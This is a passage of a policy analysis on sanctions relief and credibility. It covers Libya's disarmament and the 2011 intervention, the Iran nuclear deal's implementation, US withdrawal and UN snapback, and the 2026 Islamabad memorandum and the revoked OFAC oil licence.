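In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces fought back. The Security Council imposed new sanctions and on 17 March authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. American, British and French forces began bombing two days later. NATO took over the campaign, which lasted seven months. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

Pauly concludes that the United States and Britain went back on their assurances. The British case is clearer, because in June 2006 Britain had signed a joint letter with Libya, each promising not to use force against the other's "territorial integrity or political independence". The United States had made no such promise in writing, but in December 2003 Bush had publicly offered leaders who gave up weapons of mass destruction "an open path to better relations", and Burns had earlier said the United States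 had no interest in regime change.

The main counterargument is that the bargain concerned weapons and sanctions, and that Washington had kept its part. Nobody had promised to tolerate whatever Gaddafi did to his own people. The British letter also used the language of the UN Charter, which allows force when the Security Council authorises it.

That defence works better for stopping an attack on civilians than for removing a government. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya*, a summary of research by the political scientist Alan Kuperman, argues that NATO aimed mainly to overthrow Gaddafi. Its claim that he had not targeted civilians is much more contentious, since several of President Obama's advisers expected a massacre. But even if that claim is wrong, helping rebels to overthrow a government goes beyond protecting civilians.

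The intervention broke the broader assurance that Gaddafi had sought throughout the talks, that disarming would not leave him open to attack. On balance, it did not break the promise to lift sanctions in return for disarmament, but that distinction is unlikely to reassure a future target much. In the earlier model, h was the yearly chance that relief would end, and Libya shows that a crisis unrelated to the original demand can end it.

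The White House does not seem to have weighed the 2003 deal with Gaddafi before intervening. Pauly compared the memoirs of Obama and several of his advisers and found that the deal played almost no part in their debate. A few junior officials worried that bombing Libya might persuade countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion turned to other matters. Burns later wrote that Gaddafi had kept his side of the deal on terrorism and nuclear weapons. Apparently nobody argued that this should count in his favour, or even that the deal no longer applied.

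It is also uncertain whether keeping the programme would have saved Gaddafi. Libya's leaders thought in 2003 that they were a few years from a bomb, but their scientists had struggled for decades, and some of the equipment they had bought was obsolete. By disarming, Libya gave up some unknown chance of having a deterrent by 2011.

### What North Korea and Iran said

The Bush administration had hoped that Iran and North Korea would follow Libya's example. Days after the bombing began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had used promises of security and better relations to disarm Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said the same month that Gaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and handed it to the West, and contrasted this with Iran's refusal to give way.

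In these statements, both governments used Libya to defend their policies, but this is weak evidence that Libya changed those policies. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so the intervention cannot explain why it built them. The intervention may have made the leadership less willing to give them up, but showing this would require private records, or a change in North Korea's negotiating position that had no better explanation.

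Iran is the stronger test, because it had not built a bomb and was still deciding how far to go. Khamenei kept complaining that Washington backed away from its commitments, yet in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. Libya's fate may have made Iran ask for more in return, but it did not prevent a deal. Pauly takes this as evidence that a state can overcome a reputation for breaking its word if it offers enough reassurance in the specific case.

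## The Iran nuclear deal, 2015 to 2025

Under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* of 14 July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. In return, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union agreed to lift the sanctions they had imposed over the programme. Iran completed its first steps in six months, and relief began on 16 January 2016. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and reimposed US sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. In 2025 three European governments used a procedure in the deal to bring back UN sanctions.

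### What Iran gave up

Most power reactors run on uranium containing a few per cent of the isotope uranium-235, while a bomb needs about 90 per cent. Centrifuges raise this share, a process called enrichment. The deal limited how many centrifuges Iran could run, how far it could enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could keep. The table draws on the text of the deal and the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), the inspectors' report that triggered sanctions relief. The earlier number of centrifuges comes from Davenport's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*.

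| Part of the programme | What Iran had done by 16 January 2016 | How long the limit was to last |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges at Natanz, the main enrichment plant | Cut them from over 16,000 to 5,060, all of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Level of enrichment | Kept it to 3.67 per cent or less | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | Reduced it to 300 kg or less | 15 years |
| Fordow, a second plant inside a mountain | Stopped enriching, removed all nuclear material and kept 1,044 centrifuges | 15 years |
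| Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium for a bomb | Took out the core vessel and filled its openings with concrete | 15 years for any new reactor of this kind |
| Heavy water, which such reactors use | Reduced the stock to 130 tonnes or less | 15 years |

Most of Iran's enriched uranium left by sea on 28 December 2015, when a ship sailed for Russia with more than 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of it. Iran received natural uranium in exchange. Kerry (2015), in *Secretary of State Kerry's Update on Progress Toward Implementation Day of JCPOA*, estimated that Iran would need a year to make enough material for one bomb once it had finished all the steps the deal required. Before the deal it would have needed less than ninety days.

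Iran could reverse some of these steps more easily than others. It put its surplus centrifuges in storage at Natanz under the inspectors' seal instead of destroying them, so it could reinstall them if the deal failed. The uranium and the reactor core were harder to replace.

### Why Iran took the bet

Pauly argues that Iran accepted the deal partly because Washington had worked since 2012 to make its promise of sanctions relief more believable by separating the nuclear demand from its complaints about missiles, terrorism and human rights.

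American officials also tried to show that Israel would not attack Iran by itself. They withheld the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs Israel would have needed, and in 2012 they sent so many senior visitors to Israel that it could hardly strike without endangering one of them. Gary Samore, an adviser to President Obama at the time, called the visits "a very conscious, deliberate strategy". Many Iranians assumed Israel did nothing without American permission, which probably helped.

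The negotiators did not make Iran confess to its past work on a bomb, because American intelligence already knew about it. Jake Sullivan, one of the American negotiators, said of the Iranians, "we knew, and they knew that we knew". In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented it as proof of Iranian deceit. Pauly compared the published files with what inspectors and American intelligence had reported before the deal. He found more detail, including foreign bomb designs and a tunnel complex for metalwork, but little that changed the overall understanding of Iran's past work.

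These efforts dealt with Israel and with Iran's fear of confessing. They did much less about what Congress or the next president might do.

### Terminated by some, waived by others

In the deal, the EU promised to "terminate" its economic sanctions, and the UN sanctions were also to be terminated. The United States promised to "cease the application" of most of its sanctions.

| Sanctions | What happened in January 2016 | What could bring them back |
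|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme | The Security Council ended them, but kept temporary limits on arms and missiles | Snapback, until October 2025 |
| EU economic and financial sanctions | The EU ended them | A unanimous vote of EU governments |
| US executive orders | The president revoked four, and parts of a fifth | A new order |
| US sanctions laws | They stayed in force, and the president waived them for 120 or about 180 days at a time | A president who lets a waiver lapse |
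| US list of sanctioned people and firms | The Treasury removed Iran's main banks, shipping lines and oil companies, among others | The Treasury, by listing them again |

Most of the sanctions the United States waived were secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for doing business with the target. It kept its older embargo, which stops Americans from trading with Iran, with exceptions for passenger aircraft, carpets and food.

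The EU promised not to reimpose the sanctions it had ended unless Iran broke the deal. The US administration made the same promise with an added qualification, that it would act "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress". After eight years it would ask Congress to end some of the sanctions laws for good, but the deal could not guarantee that Congress would agree.

The deal was not a treaty, and nobody signed it. The State Department confirmed this in a November 2015 letter to Mike Pompeo, then a congressman, calling the deal a set of "political commitments". *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment* (Weybrecht, 2015) explained that Obama could act without Congress because the sanctions laws already allowed a president to waive sanctions. The same laws let the next president decide whether to keep waiving them. The department wrote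 that the deal's success would depend on verification and on Iran's knowledge that the United States could reimpose sanctions, but it mentioned nothing that would hold the United States to its own commitments.

*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that Obama contributed to the later US withdrawal by avoiding a treaty and leaving the deal unsigned. A treaty would have been politically harder to abandon, but Obama lacked the two-thirds Senate majority it required. Even a treaty might not have lasted, since Trump withdrew from the Senate-approved Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia in 2019 without asking the Senate again. Repealing the sanctions laws would have constrained a successor more, but Congress was not going to repeal them.

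Congress had already given itself a role through the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*, which barred the president from easing any statutory sanction for sixty days while Congress studied the deal. A joint resolution of disapproval would have blocked relief altogether. In September 2015 opponents had 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the number needed to end debate, so relief went ahead against the wishes of most members of Congress.

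From then on, the president had to certify every ninety days that Iran was complying and that relief was still "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done. If the president did not certify this, Congress could restore the sanctions by a fast procedure. The Act also stated, correctly, that "only Congress can permanently modify or eliminate" the sanctions, which is unlikely to have reassured Iran.

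In a paper for CNAS, Nicholas Miller recommends a similar review for future deals, arguing that it would give Congress more of a stake in them. The Iranian case is not encouraging, because the review let opponents record their objections without giving them a stake in the result.

### Why the banks stayed away

Iran's oil trade recovered quickly. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2017 that exports were almost back to their pre-sanctions level, that Iran had regained access to its funds abroad, and that its economy had grown by about 7 per cent in 2016. Crude exports peaked at 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018, more than double the level under sanctions. Foreign direct investment rose by nearly half in 2017 but was still only $5 billion, according to the service's *Iran: Efforts to Preserve Economic Benefits of the Nuclear Deal* (2019).

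Most large foreign banks did not return to Iran, and without them the country could not finance much beyond oil sales. Since 2010 the US Justice Department had fined foreign banks some $15 billion for breaching sanctions and money-laundering rules. BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion of that in 2014 over business with Iran, Cuba and Sudan. Both figures come from a Financial Times article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Banks cannot invest in Iran without US guarantees*. The banks asked for a firm promise that the department would not prosecute them if they returned to Iran, but US Secretary of State John Kerry did not get them one.

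On 12 May 2016 the US secretary of state, John Kerry, and the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, met in London with nine executives from leading European banks, including Deutsche Bank, HSBC, Credit Suisse, Barclays and BNP Paribas. Two days earlier Kerry had said that businesses "should not use the United States as an excuse" for staying out of Iran, according to USIP's *Kerry: Euro Banks Free to Deal with Iran* (2016). After the meeting Standard Chartered and Société Générale said they had no plans to resume business there.

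HSBC's chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, who had run the US Treasury's financial sanctions from 2004 to 2011, replied the next day in a Wall Street Journal article, which the advocacy group UANI (2016) circulated. He pointed out that the US government was urging foreign banks to do what it still forbade American banks to do. He also wrote that the State Department had no real part in enforcement decisions. Kerry could therefore explain the rules, but other officials would decide whether a bank had broken them.

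Adam Szubin, who was in charge of sanctions at the US Treasury, warned that the "vast majority" of dollar transactions with Iran remained illegal because they would have to pass through an American bank. Anyone who knowingly dealt with companies of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of the armed forces with large business interests, risked "the most draconian sanctions in our toolkit", a warning the Council on Foreign Relations later quoted. Washington also imposed new sanctions on eleven people and firms over Iran's missiles on 17 January 2016, one day after relief began. The deal didn't cover missiles, so these sanctions did not violate it, but they showed banks that the list of forbidden partners could still grow.

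The banks were partly overcomplying, since much of the business they refused was legal, as Kerry said. They were also being prudent, because a bank that lent to an Iranian builder might find that the Revolutionary Guards partly owned the company. GBH's *John Kerry's Awkward Push for Investment in Iran* (2016) noted that Iran ranked 130th on Transparency International's corruption index and that the international anti-money-laundering body still had exceptional concerns about the country. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supported the deal, thought such problems explained why companies hesitated.

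It is harder to tell how much the banks worried that relief would not last. GBH reported that they feared sanctions would return if Iran cheated. When a journalist asked Kerry whether bankers had raised the risk of a hostile new president, he said they had not, and that he did not believe a new president would give up the restraint on an Iranian nuclear weapon. Kerry had good reason to play down the risk, because the election was six months away and Republican candidates had promised to repudiate the deal.

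Hammond described a gap between America's "undoubted political commitment" and what European banks were experiencing. USIP's *US, EU Encourage Investment in Iran* reported that a joint American and European statement later that month encouraged trade but left the decision to firms. Under the deal, the EU was to consider export credits. Miller suggests that governments take on some of the risk through export credits and guarantees, though neither would have protected banks from prosecution in the United States.

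### The withdrawal of May 2018

Every report by the inspectors up to February 2018 found that Iran was complying. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* records two lapses, both in 2016, when Iran's heavy water exceeded 130 tonnes. Iran exported the excess each time. In March 2018 Brian Hook, the State Department official who was discussing the deal's future with the Europeans, also said that Iran was in compliance.

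Trump objected to the deal's omissions and to the expiry of its limits. In October 2017 he stopped certifying that sanctions relief was proportionate. In January 2018 he renewed the sanctions waivers but said he would do so again only in return for inspections of any site on request, no expiry dates on the nuclear limits, severe sanctions on missile development, and stronger allied action against Iran's support for armed groups in the region.

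Some of these complaints had substance. The cap on centrifuges at Natanz would have expired in January 2026, and most of the limits on enrichment by 2031. But to get the deal, the United States had accepted those dates and set aside missiles and regional conduct. Pauly describes Trump's policy as re-entangling the demands that Obama had separated. Hook dismissed the deal as "a political commitment by an administration that's no longer in office", according to The Algemeiner's *US Diplomat Leading Negotiations With Europe on Future of Iran Deal*.

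Britain, France and Germany tried for months to negotiate a supplement that would satisfy Trump, and a senior American official said afterwards that the two sides "got close". On 8 May, four days before the next waiver was due, Trump announced that the United States would stop implementing the deal.

Trump did not use the deal's own complaint procedure or the Review Act's procedure for breaches. Either would have been awkward to use without evidence that Iran had broken the nuclear terms. Congress had been free to restore the sanctions by the fast procedure since October but had not done so. The decision therefore rested with Trump alone, and he needed only to let the waivers lapse, sign new orders and have the Treasury relist Iran's banks and companies.

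The United States reimposed the sanctions in two stages. From 7 August 2018 they covered Iran's purchases of dollars, its trade in gold and metals, and its car industry. From 5 November they also covered oil, banking and shipping. Eight countries, including China and India, received 180-day exceptions that let them keep buying some Iranian oil, but the Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that Washington would not renew any of them when they expired on 2 May. Iran's oil exports appeared to have fallen below 1 million barrels a day by January 2019, though they were hard to measure because tankers were switching off their transponders. In 2020 exports were below half a million barrels a day.

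Pauly treats the collapse in oil exports as a natural experiment. Iran made concessions between 2013 and 2015, when its exports had fallen to just over 1 million barrels a day. After 2018 they fell to half that, but Iran expanded its nuclear programme instead of conceding. In the earlier inequality, the harm from sanctions (S) rose while the chance of relief after compliance (r) collapsed.

The comparison is suggestive, but other things had changed too. Washington now had twelve demands, some of which Iran took as a call for the end of its government, so complying would have meant giving up far more. The other powers that had negotiated the deal no longer supported the pressure. Trump said in January 2020 that he "couldn't care less" whether Iran negotiated, so it is doubtful that the later sanctions were meant to win a concession.

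Iran kept to the limits for a year after the withdrawal while it asked the Europeans for help. In May 2019 it began to exceed the limits in steps. It stopped selling its surplus enriched uranium and heavy water, restarted enrichment at Fordow, and raised the level of enrichment to 4.5 per cent, then 20 and finally 60. Pauly thinks Iran designed these steps to be reversible and to create pressure of its own. The slow start fits that view, but Iran could not reverse what its engineers learned about newer centrifuges.

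### Europe's attempts to keep trade going

European governments still thought the deal was worth keeping, and in 2018 they tried to give Iran the relief that the United States had withdrawn. They first used the blocking statute, a 1996 EU regulation that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions and lets them sue for losses the sanctions cause. That August, the EU extended the statute to the restored Iran sanctions.

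Companies that obeyed the EU's blocking statute risked losing the American market, and European authorities had seldom penalized companies for disobeying it. Firms with large American interests left Iran. The French oil company Total, which had signed a contract in 2017 to develop part of Iran's largest gas field, withdrew in August 2018. European purchases of Iranian oil fell to zero, and the Belgium-based payments network SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks that the United States had put back on its sanctions list.

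In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX to handle trade with Iran without banks having to send money into or out of the country. If a German firm sold medicine to an Iranian hospital and an Italian firm bought Iranian pistachios, the Italian firm would pay the German one, and the hospital would pay the pistachio grower.

INSTEX solved the payment problem but not the fear of punishment, because American sanctions also applied to indirect trade and Washington could have sanctioned INSTEX itself. Its founders began with food and medicine, which the sanctions generally exempted already. INSTEX also needed Europeans to buy enough from Iran to balance what they sold, and without oil they bought little. It completed only one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020. Its owners closed it in 2023 and blamed Iran for obstructing it.

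The EU's sanctions relief remained legally intact for years after the American relief ended, but it was worth very little. When one sanctioning state can shut foreign firms out of its market, the value of the relief other states promise depends on that state's cooperation.

### The guarantee that nobody could give

President Biden wanted to return to the deal, and indirect talks began in Vienna in April 2021, with other governments carrying messages between the American and Iranian delegations. Pauly reports that by the sixth round, in June, the two sides had settled most of the technical questions. But Iran also wanted assurance that no later president would withdraw from the deal as Trump had. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, complained that the Americans had "violated the nuclear deal at no cost" and now refused to guarantee that it would not happen again.

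A senior American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make". That slightly overstates the problem, because Congress could have repealed the sanctions laws, which would have made another reversal slower and harder. But Biden did not have the votes for repeal or for a treaty, and even repeal would have left a successor's emergency powers intact. Biden could promise only what he himself would do, and his term was due to end in January 2025.

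The negotiators therefore looked for substitutes. One was a fixed grace period in which foreign companies could carry out existing contracts without penalty if the United States withdrew again. This would have helped a firm with a two-year contract but done little for a longer project such as building an oil terminal. It would also have relied on an American promise about what a later American government would do, and Iran had stopped believing such promises.

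Another idea was for Iran to keep its newer centrifuges in sealed storage at home, instead of destroying them or sending them abroad, so that it could quickly start enriching again if sanctions relief ended. This arrangement did not depend on anyone's word, but it made the deal less valuable to the United States because Iran could also break the seals without provocation.

The Trump administration had deliberately made relief harder to restore by adding new listings in its last years, building what its supporters called a "sanctions wall". It designated the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation in April 2019, Iran's central bank under a counterterrorism order that September, and the national oil company under the same order in October 2020. Any oil trade depended on the bank and the company, so to restore the relief of 2016, Biden would have had to lift sanctions formally imposed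 on terrorism grounds and defend that decision in Congress.

Biden's negotiators were ready to lift many of these listings, but in 2022 he refused to remove the Guards from the list of terrorist organisations. The listing made little economic difference because the Guards were under several other sanctions, but Iran treated it as a test of good faith and American opponents of the deal treated it as a test of resolve. The talks also stalled over Iran's demand that inspectors close their investigation into uranium traces at undeclared Iranian sites, and ended without agreement in September 2022.

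Pauly concludes that Biden could not overcome America's reputation for having so recently gone back on its word. This probably explains a good part of the failure to revive the deal. But a government that doubts a deal for other reasons can ask for a guarantee it knows it won't get, and Iran had other reasons by 2022. It was selling more and more oil to China despite the sanctions, and its nuclear programme was far more advanced than in 2015.

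### How snapback worked

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) got round the risk of a veto on restoring sanctions by reversing the question on which the Council votes. Together with the text of the deal, it laid down these steps:

1. A government that took part in the deal complains to a joint commission of all the parties, which has fifteen days to settle the matter. Foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board then have another fifteen, and the commission gets five more days to consider the board's opinion.
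2. If the complaint remains unsettled, the government can notify the Security Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". This starts a thirty-day clock.
3. The Council has to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions ended. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
4. Unless that resolution passes, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.

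The whole snapback process could take as little as 65 days. The Security Council had to vote to continue sanctions relief, so the United States, Britain or France could end the relief with a veto, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this. If nobody used snapback, the power would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption.

The resolution gave firms some protection by not applying returning sanctions retroactively to contracts signed beforehand, provided that the work was consistent with the deal and with the old resolutions. Read literally, the second condition removes much of this protection, since the old resolutions banned the trade that firms would have been worried about. *Explaining UN 'Snapback' in the Iran Deal*, a commentary by the British research institute RUSI, warned in 2015 that the provisions contained problematic ambiguities.

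The first attempt to use snapback failed. In August 2020 the United States notified the Council of Iran's breaches. It had left the deal two years before, but argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members, including Britain, France and Germany, rejected or declined to support this claim, and the Council took no action.

On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany sent their own notification to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Iran then had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and it had restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. The three governments offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran's response did not satisfy them, and their power to restore the sanctions was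 due to expire in October.

On 19 September 2025, a Security Council resolution to keep UN sanctions on Iran lifted won four of fifteen votes. It needed nine, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin. The UN sanctions returned at midnight on 27 September, and the next day the EU restored the economic sanctions it had ended in 2016.

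Russia and China called the procedure invalid. They argued that the three European governments had not exhausted the deal's dispute process, and that states that had failed to deliver the promised relief had no right to accuse Iran of non-performance. The Europeans replied that they had begun that process in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches were clear.

The wording favours the Europeans on the first point, because the resolution asks only for a notification from a participant that believes there has been a significant breach. The deal does ask for a description of good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute process, but a footnote in it keeps its provisions separate from those of the resolution. The second objection is stronger as an argument about fairness than as a legal one, because the three had never left the deal and had tried, though feebly, to keep relief going. Snapback could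 restore the legal obligation without a vote, but it could not make Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, enforce the sanctions, which both refused to recognise.

Iran had no comparable remedy when the United States withdrew in 2018. The resolution counts Iran as a participant, so Iran could formally have notified the Council of American non-performance, but the only possible result would have been the return of UN sanctions against Iran. It could also complain to the joint commission, whose advisory board could give only a non-binding opinion. Nothing in the deal required the United States to pay compensation or give up anything it valued.

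The United States broke the deal first and faced no penalty under it. The deal did allow Iran to stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". Iran used that right from 2019, and European governments then cited its breaches as grounds for snapback.

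## Iran and Syria in 2025 and 2026: a revocable licence and a repealed law

The United States next gave Iran sanctions relief in June 2026, after a war. On 22 June the Treasury announced a licence that let Iran sell its oil openly, but it revoked the licence on 7 July. Between May 2025 and August 2026 the same administration removed almost all American sanctions on Syria, and Congress repealed the harshest of the laws behind them. The two cases differed in their targets as well as in the legal form of the relief. Iran's government was still in an armed dispute with Washington, while rebels had overthrown the Syrian government that the sanctions were meant to punish.

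### The Islamabad memorandum

Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. After a ceasefire on 8 April and a failed round of talks, the United States blockaded Iran's ports. Pakistan kept mediating, and on 17 June President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, electronically signed a fourteen-point memorandum named after Islamabad.

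The *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (Iran Watch, 2026) gave the United States and Iran 60 days to negotiate a final deal on sanctions and Iran's nuclear programme, with an extension if both agreed. Some American promises on sanctions took effect at once, but the largest had to wait for the final deal.

| Paragraph | What the United States promised | When |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Treasury waivers for exports of Iranian oil and oil products, and for related banking, insurance and transport | On signing, and until sanctions end |
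| 11 | Full use of Iran's frozen or restricted funds | By a procedure to be agreed during the talks |
| 9 | No new sanctions and no extra forces in the region, while Iran left its nuclear programme as it was | Until the final deal |
| 6 | A plan, with regional partners, worth at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction | Details to be settled in the final deal |
| 7 | An end to all sanctions, including those of the UN | On a schedule to be agreed in the final deal |

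Washington had therefore agreed to waive the oil sanctions first and to end sanctions only later, if at all. According to The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026), a senior American official called the arrangement "a dial", meaning that the United States would increase the relief if Iran behaved better. Washington could also reduce the relief, and the memorandum did not define good behaviour.

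Iran promised its best efforts to let merchant ships pass safely through the strait, free of charge for 60 days. It also reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons. The final deal would settle what happened to its enriched uranium, and would at least require Iran to dilute it under international supervision. Iran could therefore take back everything it had given up, which was a sensible precaution for a government that had lost its sanctions relief in 2018. The United States offered a licence that it could cancel. Neither side stood to lose much if the other cheated, but either could end the deal in a day.

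Other paragraphs made the bargain more fragile. Under paragraph 13, talks on the final deal would start only once both sides had begun to carry out the ceasefire, the end of the blockade, the reopening of the strait, the oil waivers and the release of funds, and the talks depended on all five continuing. In paragraph 12, the two sides promised a mechanism to monitor compliance but did not create one, so no agreed body could decide who had broken the terms. In paragraph 1, they declared an end to fighting by their allies, including in Lebanon. Israel was fighting there and had not signed, which made it a potential spoiler of the kind Pauly describes.

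### What General License X allowed

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) set General License X to expire on 21 August. The licence covered the production, sale and delivery of Iranian crude, petroleum products and petrochemicals, along with services such as insurance, crewing and refuelling. Buyers could pay in dollars, even if the seller was on a sanctions list. ABC News' *FAQ* (2026) noted that Iran had not sold oil in dollars since 2007. It also predicted that Iran would get a better price, because customers could no longer demand a discount for the risk of breaking American law.

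The administration played down the concession. A senior official told reporters that sanctions had only forced Iran to sell its oil to China cheaply and had not stopped the sales (Al-Monitor, 2026). The official called the waiver a fair concession that would also help lower world oil prices.

The licence was narrower than the waivers offered in paragraph 10, which were to last until sanctions ended and had no conditions attached. It ran for 60 days, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, linked it to Iranian commitments to allow free transit through the strait and admit international inspectors. Shana (2026), the news service of Iran's oil ministry, treated the commitment on inspectors as only Bessent's claim, so the two governments were describing the agreement differently within a week of signing it. The published memorandum does not require new inspections before a final deal, although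 Iran may have agreed to them in follow-up talks in Switzerland.

On 25 June the law firm WilmerHale warned its clients that the administration might revoke the licence before August. WilmerHale's *New Iran Authorization Implements Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) cited an earlier licence, General License H, which in 2016 had let foreign subsidiaries of American companies trade with Iran. OFAC revoked that licence after the 2018 withdrawal and gave the subsidiaries only a short period to wind down.

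WilmerHale also doubted that 60 days was long enough for a newcomer to find a safe trading partner, agree a contract, ship the oil and get paid. Iran's Revolutionary Guards were still on the American list of foreign terrorist organisations, so victims of terrorism could sue companies whose business had helped the Guards, even if those companies had followed the Treasury's licence exactly. A licence could not remove that risk, which probably kept some companies away from trade that the Treasury wanted to allow.

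Twelve days after the warning, OFAC replaced the licence with *General License X1* (2026), which banned new purchases and loadings from 7 July and gave companies until 17 July to wind down existing business. During those ten days, any payment to a sanctioned Iranian party had to go into a blocked account in the United States.

These terms protected buyers better than they protected Iran. Suppose a refinery in eastern China had bought a cargo that left Iran on 1 July. The voyage takes about three weeks, so the ship would still have been at sea when the ten-day wind-down period ended. If the refinery had paid during that period and followed the rules, Iran would have given up its oil while the money stayed in an American account. When relief of this kind is revoked, the target can lose money on sales it has already made, as well as losing future sales.

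### What each government says went wrong

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz again on 20 June, two days after the signing and before the licence was public. Its military command blamed Israel's attacks in Lebanon and its failure to withdraw from the south of the country, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Iran closes Hormuz Strait again in response to breach of MoU*. The United States issued the licence anyway, and the strait reopened. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, then welcomed the results so far, listing an oil waiver, a lifted blockade and the release of some frozen assets, according to NDTV's *US Lifts Oil Sanctions On Iran Till August 21*.

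The arrangement ended in a dispute over who controlled the shipping. Under paragraph 5, Iran was to arrange safe passage and discuss the strait's future administration with Oman, but the paragraph did not specify which route ships had to take. The United States coordinated a southern route along Oman's coast. Schuler (2026) reports in *U.S. Revokes Iran Oil Waiver After Hormuz Attacks, Launches New Military Strikes* that three tankers came under attack near that route within two days in early July. The American military blamed Iran, called the attacks "a clear violation of the ceasefire" and struck Iranian targets on 7 July, the day the Treasury revoked the licence.

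Iran says that the United States broke the memorandum first. *Iran's Foreign Ministry statement on Explicit Violation of Clause 10* (2026) called the revocation a grave violation and insisted that Iran had tried in good faith to meet its own obligations. The speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, accused the United States of a longer list of violations, including interference with Iran's arrangements in the strait, threats of further strikes, attacks on southern Iran and Israel's operations in Lebanon (Bernama, *US Violated MoU According To Iran's Parliament Speaker Mohammad Bagher, IRNA Reports*). Later in July, Araghchi said that opening the alternative route had itself broken the memorandum, according to *US opening of parallel Hormuz route deliberate violation of MoU* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster.

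The order of events counts against Iran on the licence itself. The attacks on the tankers came before the revocation and are hard to reconcile with a promise of best efforts for safe passage, even if Iran had reason to object to the southern route. Argus Media, which reports on energy markets, also attributes the collapse to Iranian attacks on ships during the dispute over the strait in *Iran says 60-day MOU window 'no longer relevant'* (2026). Iran's closure of 20 June further weakens its claim of steady compliance.

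Iran has a better case on two other points. Paragraph 10 contained no exception that let Washington withdraw the waivers, and paragraph 1 did cover Lebanon, whether or not the United States could make Israel stop fighting. Clyde & Co's *OFAC General License X1* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, describes both sides as reportedly continuing hostilities over the strait after the licence was issued. The episode therefore looks more like a failed ceasefire than a compliant target losing its relief. The licence was one of the easiest things for Washington to take back, and it would have been just as easy to revoke if Iran had kept the strait open throughout.

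### Relief that Washington could not give alone

Even if General License X had lasted, it would have lifted only American prohibitions. Snapback had restored the UN sanctions in September 2025, and the European Union had then restored its own, including a ban on buying Iranian oil, so a refinery in Rotterdam could not use the licence. It was most useful to Iran's existing customers, such as refineries in China, because Beijing regards the snapback as invalid and had not stopped the trade.

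In paragraph 7 the United States also promised to end the UN sanctions, which only the Security Council can do. Britain and France had helped to trigger snapback, were not parties to the memorandum and could each veto the necessary resolution. They could have asked Iran for concessions of their own, whatever it had agreed with Washington.

Governments also disagree about whether there are any UN sanctions left to end. Iran, Russia and China hold that snapback never restored the old measures, so a vote to terminate them would concede that it had. Careful drafting could probably avoid this problem, for example by stating that no such measures apply after a certain date. But the memorandum was not carefully drafted on this point, and treats the Security Council's resolutions as if they were those of the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, a separate body that cannot impose sanctions.

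Paragraph 14 called for a binding Security Council resolution to endorse the final deal. That resolution would have been the natural way to settle the UN sanctions, but it would not have secured relief from American sanctions. The Council also endorsed the 2015 deal, and Trump withdrew the United States from it less than three years later.

### New sanctions and new conditions

The 60 days ended on 17 August. That day, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said talks on sanctions and the nuclear programme had never begun.

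A week later the Treasury announced a campaign it called "Economic D-Day". Mr. Sanctions' *August 24, 2026* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the official notices, shows that OFAC added many Iranian names to its sanctions list and issued a new sanctions determination for Iran's aviation, digital asset, gold, shipping and technology sectors. OFAC also suspended two general licences, one for sports exchanges and one for academic exchanges. Both dated from President Obama's time and had remained in force after the 2018 withdrawal. Their suspension gives companies little reason to expect that a licence becomes safer with age.

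Paragraph 9 had ruled out new sanctions before a final deal. The August measures broke that promise only if the memorandum was still in force, and Iran was inconsistent about whether it was. In July Baghaei said that Iran would not fulfil its obligations while the United States was violating the agreement, according to Aaj News' *Iran says Islamabad MoU in 'crisis phase', blames US for violating deal* (2026). But Iran has continued to treat the text as a statement of what it is owed.

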